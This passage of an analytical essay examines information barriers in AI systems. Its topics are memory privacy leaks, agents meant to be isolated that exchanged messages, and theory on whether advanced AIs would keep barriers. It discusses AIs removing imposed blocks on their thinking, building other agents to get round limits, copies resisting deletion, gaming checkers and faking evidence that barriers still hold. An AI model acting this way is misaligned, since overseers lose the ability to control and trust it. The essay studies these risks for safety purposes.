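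An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can easily break such norms. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have this kind of memory, according to *PersistBench* (2026). *PersistBench* tests a common arrangement in which the model receives the stored memories along with its instructions. The model may therefore see a user's medical history while it helps her write to her landlord, and must rely on its own judgment to leave the history out.

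Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues built a test of this in 2025 called CIMemories, which *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes. The assistant has a detailed profile of an invented user in its memory and gets a task such as applying for a bank loan. The test specifies which personal details are appropriate to share for each task. Including medical history in the loan application, for example, counts as a violation.

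*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% in leading models. That maximum is not typical, and models released since the test may do better. However, a good score may not last, because *Privacy Collapse* warns that further training for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's judgment about what to share. For example, a model trained to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

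Counting the details that an assistant repeats also misses some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses a test much closer to noninterference. It varies which memories the model receives and checks whether an observer can tell from an ordinary answer if a particular memory was among them. Suppose an assistant that knows its user is pregnant plans a weekend away for her and her colleagues. The plan never mentions the pregnancy, but it includes no wine tasting or skiing. If the assistant would have included both without that memory, the information has leaked, even if none of the colleagues notices.

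The more reliable remedy is to choose the memories before the model sees them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues for software outside the model that labels whatever goes into memory and checks the labels whenever something comes out. For the loan application, the software would pass on the user's income and withhold her medical history. For a disability insurance claim, it would have to pass on both. Someone must write rules for these choices or train another model to make them, and if the software withholds too much, the user gets a worse application without being told why.

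### Enforcing the separation from outside

AI instances that are run separately may still communicate with one another. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a report for the AI evaluation organization METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

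A barrier between instances therefore requires something outside them that controls every route by which information could pass and blocks it by default. Instructions to keep apart are not enough, however clear they are. The instances must also be unable to change those controls or the logs of their actions. The developer is likely to overlook some routes, so she should test the separation by changing the secret on one side and checking for any difference on the other.

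External controls are easier to inspect than a model's weights. A buyer who wants to be sure that a seller's AI delegate doesn't know the seller's minimum price could read the delegate's rules and the full record of what it was shown. He would still need proof that the instance he inspected is the one making the offers, and that no better-informed copy is telling it what to say.

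## Whether an advanced AI would build and keep such barriers

Developers impose most of the barriers between AI instances, but a capable AI may increasingly set up its own. Claude already starts subagents for parts of a job. An AI that ran many copies of itself could keep a fact from one of them when that copy's ignorance was useful, but it could also bypass the barrier as soon as knowing the fact became more useful. Most of the work on what such an AI would do is theoretical, and much of it predates today's language models.

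### Why an AI that seeks knowledge might still want a barrier

The case for expecting barriers has four steps:

1. Knowledge helps with most goals, so a capable agent usually tries to get it.
2. When an agent has a reason not to know something, the reason usually concerns a few facts and a few decisions.
3. A barrier can keep those facts from whoever makes those decisions and leave them available for everything else.
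4. An agent that wants the benefit of ignorance can therefore get it by dividing itself, and go on seeking knowledge almost everywhere.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument for the first step. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies they have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He thought such systems would try to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

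In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed more cautiously that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" because it improves their decisions. He listed several exceptions. An agent may not need its own knowledge if it has reliable expert advice, or getting the knowledge may take more resources than it is worth. Its goals may include not knowing certain facts, or it may do better without knowledge because of commitments it has made or what others think of it. Bostrom pointed out that Good's theorem, the usual proof that information never has negative value, assumes that other agents can't see inside the agent that is learning.

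Most of these exceptions fit the second step. The agent with an expert adviser still benefits from knowledge, but the adviser holds it. The resources that knowledge requires are a different kind of exception, because saving them can be a reason to know less about everything, and a barrier would not help with that. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

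The last two steps are inferences from what banks, courts and intelligence services do, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom argues for them. In an invented example, an AI manages a company's property and could learn the lowest price the owner would accept for a warehouse. Knowing the price would gain it 1 on each of 40 decisions about repairs and insurance, but lose it 15 in talks with a buyer. If the AI never learns the price, it gains nothing. If it learns the price and uses it everywhere, it gains 40 − 15 = 25. If it keeps the price from the copy that negotiates, and running the barrier takes away 2, it gains 40 − 2 = 38.

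If the barrier itself caused a loss of 20, the AI would do better to go without it and accept the loss of 15. A capable AI would therefore put barriers around only a few facts, so they needn't interfere with its general search for knowledge.

The argument assumes a lasting agent with its own goals. The essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* points out that a modern AI system may consist of dozens of models started on demand for brief tasks, with no persistent entity behind them. In such a system, whoever assembles the models decides where the barriers go.

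### Making money from an agent's disagreement with itself

Omohundro's reasoning also implies that an AI would have a motive to remove barriers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that a self-improving system will try to remove all its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources, because others could exploit them. A barrier inside an agent creates something very like an irrationality. Suppose one part of an AI knows about the bid for Company A and values its shares at 120, while another part doesn't know and values them at 100. An outsider can buy shares from the uninformed part at 105 and sell them to the informed part at 115. The AI ends up with the same shares as before but has lost 10 on each.

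A bank avoids this by forbidding its merger team to trade, and an AI could do the same by letting only one part of itself trade. The AI would still miss the profit it could have made from knowing about the bid, but the barrier is meant to prevent that profit.

The theorem behind Omohundro's argument may also prove less than he needs. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that the theorem shows an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited in some circumstances, but doesn't directly show that the agent will be driven to become consistent. Bostrom adds that an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs and may gain by it. So an AI could reasonably keep a barrier whose inconsistencies nobody can exploit.

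### The basement and the number 333

It is fairly simple to keep a newly arrived fact from one copy of an AI, but much harder to stop a single mind from knowing something that follows from everything else it knows.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, discussed a hypothetical limit that would make an AI not model a particular part of reality, or model it only crudely. Ideally the AI would also not want to model it, even after reflecting on its own design. One use would be to stop an AI from modelling human minds in detail, because the AI could use a detailed model to manipulate its programmers, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build a lasting epistemic exclusion.

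His main worry was that most facts are linked to many others. He asked how one could make an AI that predicted everything else in the world very well but neither knew nor wanted to know what was in your basement. To predict your electricity bill, for example, the AI needs to explain why the house uses more power than the upstairs rooms account for. It might invent a quantity called "unexplained load" that rises on hot days. It would then have worked out that there is a refrigerator in the basement, even without an official model of the basement.

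His other example was a mathematician who never knows whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 is divisible by 3. The mathematician would have to skip this check for 333 alone. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also be a problem, because the answer is 333 and the question contains its factors. Whether 333 is prime follows from arithmetic that the mathematician needs for other problems, so there is no stored fact to delete.

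Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar difficulty with forbidding actions. If a designer forbids an AI's preferred option, its next choice may be a near copy that the rule doesn't cover. The unexplained load is a near copy of a model of the basement. Language models have already filled such gaps in experiments. In one, a model identified a city from its distances to other places.

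However, Yudkowsky thought a partial exclusion might be enough in practice, because it would only have to serve the particular purpose people had for it. If the purpose is to keep burglars from learning that the basement contains a valuable painting, an AI that infers the refrigerator's presence does no harm.

### Recognizing what belongs behind the barrier

To avoid thinking about the basement, an AI has to recognize when a thought is about the basement. Whatever does this must already have some description of what to avoid. Banks give the job of screening information to compliance officers above the wall. An AI could give it to a separate program that checks all information before it reaches the protected part of the AI.

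A wider boundary is easier to draw without knowing the secret, but it blocks more useful information. Suppose the program has to keep a seller's minimum price of 60 from her delegate. If it deletes every message containing the number 60, the delegate may notice that it receives messages mentioning 59 and 61 but never 60. If the program instead deletes every price, it reveals nothing about the minimum and doesn't need to know it. But the delegate then also loses the recent sale prices of similar goods, which it needs to negotiate well.

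In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) considered a very wide boundary. They wanted researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without modelling people, partly because the work of such systems would be easier to check. If an AI that knows nothing about its checkers designs a city's transit system and the design looks good, it probably is good, whereas an AI that has learned what people approve of may produce one that only looks good. They compared the second AI to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

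Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Say half of an AI's designs are good, and the checkers approve 95% of the good ones. If the AI doesn't model the checkers, they also approve 10% of the bad ones, so the chance that an approved design is good is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 90%.

If the AI knows what the checkers tend to miss and they approve 60% of its bad designs, the chance falls to about 61%. The same inspection is much more informative when the AI doesn't know what the checkers tend to miss.

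Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that an AI with a good model of human psychology would find it easier to manipulate people or hide what it was doing. An AI that represents what people value could also pursue the opposite because of a programming error, and this could do more damage than the same error in a puzzle-solving program.

They acknowledged that avoiding models of people is difficult. A transit system is for people, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle gives some clues about whoever set it. An AI also needs to understand people to work out what a vague request means. They suggested that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading language models learn from human text, so this barrier would have to be added after they had already learned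 about people.

In this case, the exclusion benefits the people doing the checking. An AI pursuing its own goals would have no reason to want it and might have good reason to remove it.

### When the AI finds the block

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) notes that any agent that is part of its environment and has a wide enough range of actions could in principle rewrite its own code. A block on such an agent's thinking would then last only if the agent chose not to remove it.

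The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an advanced AI would not leave such a barrier alone for long. The post concerns the risk that an AI thinking carefully about superintelligent AIs elsewhere in the universe might change its behaviour because of what it expects them to want, letting them influence it without any contact. According to the post, Yudkowsky suggested preventing an early, limited superintelligence from thinking about these distant AIs at all.

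The post describes a hypothetical AI built for one narrow task, whose designers have made it care about people. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers pursue an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth, and it starts to wonder whether its own creators are what they seem. It then notices that its thinking fails strangely whenever it considers distant superintelligences. Its creators appear to have put this block there to protect it. But a hostile superintelligence that had already influenced the AI might have wanted the same block, so the AI feels obliged to remove it and check.

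The author concludes that such exclusions are "generally metastable", meaning roughly that they last until something disturbs them. The author would prefer to give the AI sound defences of its own, but admits to having no idea how. The author also concedes that the post offers only one scenario and that there are obvious, valid objections to generalizing from it.

The scenario is weak evidence about most barriers. The AI is alarmed because it finds a block that nobody had told it about, and developers could explain the block in advance, though an AI this suspicious might distrust the explanation too. A block on a rival's price list would also hardly suggest alien interference. A more ordinary and more convincing worry is that an AI that notices a gap in its knowledge has a reason to investigate, because the gap may be causing mistakes.

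Omohundro argued more broadly in his talk that if changing itself would serve a system's goals, the system will treat any barriers as "problems to solve". If its designers made it feel revulsion at altering its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and alter that instead. He was discussing limits on self-improvement, but the same methods would work against limits on knowledge. Barriers between instances can fail in a similar way, as they did when the OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026 despite their supposed isolation.

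An AI that puts up a barrier for its own benefit has more reason to keep it, but that reason can disappear while the barrier is in place. Suppose a seller sends a delegate with orders not to sell below 90, without telling him that she would accept 60. If a buyer who values the item at 80 starts to walk away, the seller would gain by telling the delegate her true minimum. But if buyers expect her to do that, even one who values the item at 110 will refuse to offer 90, and the barrier will have gained her nothing. Before the talks begin, an AI in her position therefore has to make the barrier hard for itself to lift.

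### Knowing a fact without a motive to use it

Some of the harm people hope to prevent by keeping an agent ignorant comes from what the agent wants to do with its knowledge. It may be possible to remove that motive and leave the knowledge in place.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use diagrams whose arrows show what affects what to identify two kinds of incentive. An agent may have an incentive to observe something, as when a program that sorts job applications would do its assigned task better by using applicants' ethnicity. It may also have an incentive to control something, as when an AI could get more reward by tampering with the mechanism that rewards it.

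Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove the incentive to control. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way. In words, the diagram is:

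- agent's action → person's position → whether the short way is open → reward
- agent's action → route taken → reward

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to count rewards that reach it along the second line but not those it gets by moving the person. They therefore score each action as if the person's position had been whatever it would have been under some default action. Let a be the action, ā the default, and Z the person's position. The ordinary score is

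U(a, Zₐ),

and the path-specific score is

U(a, Z_ā).

The simplest version scores the agent as if the person were always on the path. Barging and then taking the short way now scores nothing, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1.

The agent still knows where the person is and responds to that. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Its score gives it no reason to push the person in or to pull them out.

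Removing the motive is enough only if the agent is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated recommendation system that received a reward of 1 for each article a user clicked. Users grew more interested in the topics the system showed them, so an ordinary system gradually pushed them towards predictable tastes. Path-specific scoring slowed that change without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. It didn't stop the change, because even random recommendations shifted users' tastes a little.

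The method also requires a correct diagram, and someone has to decide which things the agent should have no motive to control. Calculating the score requires estimating what would have happened under the default action. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't establish this, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Suppose a bank's AI both advises a client on a possible bid for Company A and manages a portfolio containing Company A's shares. An ordinary objective gives it a motive to talk the client into bidding. With a path-specific objective, the bank could remove that motive by scoring the portfolio as if the client had received neutral advice. But the AI would still know about the possible bid and could buy more shares because of it. Path-specific objectives protect the client from manipulation but don't prevent insider trading. Preventing that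 requires a barrier between the knowledge and the orders. Path-specific objectives also wouldn't make a negotiator's claim of ignorance credible, because the negotiator would still have the information.

Goals that give an AI no reason to control something may last longer than barriers that prevent it from doing so. Omohundro thinks that systems will usually protect their goals but expects them to work around obstacles, and an AI with such goals has no obstacle to work around. This is an inference from two separate lines of research, and it holds only if training produced the goals the designers intended.

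### Copies that never saw the fact, and copies that no longer exist

If a fact isn't in the weights, an AI can start a new copy of itself that doesn't know the fact. This avoids one problem with epistemic exclusion, because the copy has no block in its thinking to discover. The copy may still infer the fact, so somebody has to check the material it receives for hints.

Deleting the informed copy after it has done its work could leave a robber or a foreign intelligence service with nobody to threaten, provided that no backup or other record of the secret survives. Human barriers can rarely offer this protection. However, the copy's conclusions survive, and they may give the secret away. If an AI reads a patient's file, recommends a well-known cancer drug and is then deleted, anyone who sees the recommendation can guess the diagnosis.

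The copy might resist deletion. Bostrom thinks an agent that can easily duplicate itself need not care much about preserving any particular copy, as long as its goals survive. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy of many matters less, but expects that each copy will usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. Who is right probably depends on how well the copies can check one another's commitment to those goals. In either case, anyone relying on deletion should control the process from outside the copy.

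Temporary copies could also reduce one of the main drawbacks of compartments, that separated parts miss connections, as the American services did in 2001. A service with ten compartments can't let an analyst read them all and then erase what she read from her memory. An AI could start a copy that reads all ten, reports only which two contain related facts, and is then deleted. There are 45 possible pairs, so a report that names one pair or none reveals at most about 5.5 bits. Even that could be too much if knowing which two compartments are related gives the secret away, and a thief who broke in while the copy was running would get the contents of all ten.

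### What would convince the other side

Bostrom suggests that an agent might reassure outsiders by making it one of its final goals to honour its commitments, and letting them verify that it has this goal. John Danaher, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds this odd. He expects the agent to hide its real goals from its partners behind a superficial mask. If he is right, an AI's description of its own goals is no more reliable than the sworn statements from KPMG's staff.

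It is easier to check what information an AI has received than what its goals are. A seller can show the buyer a log of everything that reached her AI delegate. She can then keep the informed copy's records secret, or delete them, because the log would include anything that copy had passed to the delegate. Before the talks, she could also give the buyer a cryptographic fingerprint of the delegate's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so he could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the delegate's instructions.

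The seller could have an independent company run the delegate on its own computers and handle all the delegate's messages, to prove that the log is complete and that the inspected delegate is the one making the offers. The buyer would then have to trust the company instead of the seller's AI, much as the public has to trust the trustee of a blind trust.

This wouldn't work for knowledge that may be in the weights, because no log of a conversation shows what a model learned in training.

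### The strongest reasons on each side

The best reason to expect such barriers is that an AI that deals with many others would lose business without them. Banks keep ethical walls partly because clients would not confide in a firm whose traders could read their files. An AI that advised rival companies would be in the same position. Its barriers could be cheaper and tighter than a bank's, because new copies start with no memories and are easy to test. The AI would not need any block in its own thinking, so most objections to epistemic exclusion would not apply, and it could go on learning everything else.

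On the other hand, most of the benefits of ignorance come from other agents' reactions or from the knower's own weaknesses. An AI that reasons better than people has less bias to protect itself from. An AI with no serious rivals, a case Bostrom also discusses, needs nobody's trust to get what it wants, so by Good's theorem it has little reason to avoid free information. Such an AI would keep a barrier for the sake of the people the barrier protects only if its goals included protecting them. It would also be the AI best able to get around a barrier people imposed on it and to fake evidence that the barrier was still in place.

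Barriers between copies therefore seem likely while AI systems must compete for the trust of people who can inspect them. A lasting gap inside one capable mind seems much less likely, though the arguments against it are theoretical and the most detailed one rests on a single story. As an AI becomes more powerful, its interest in keeping a barrier may weaken just as people come to depend on it more.
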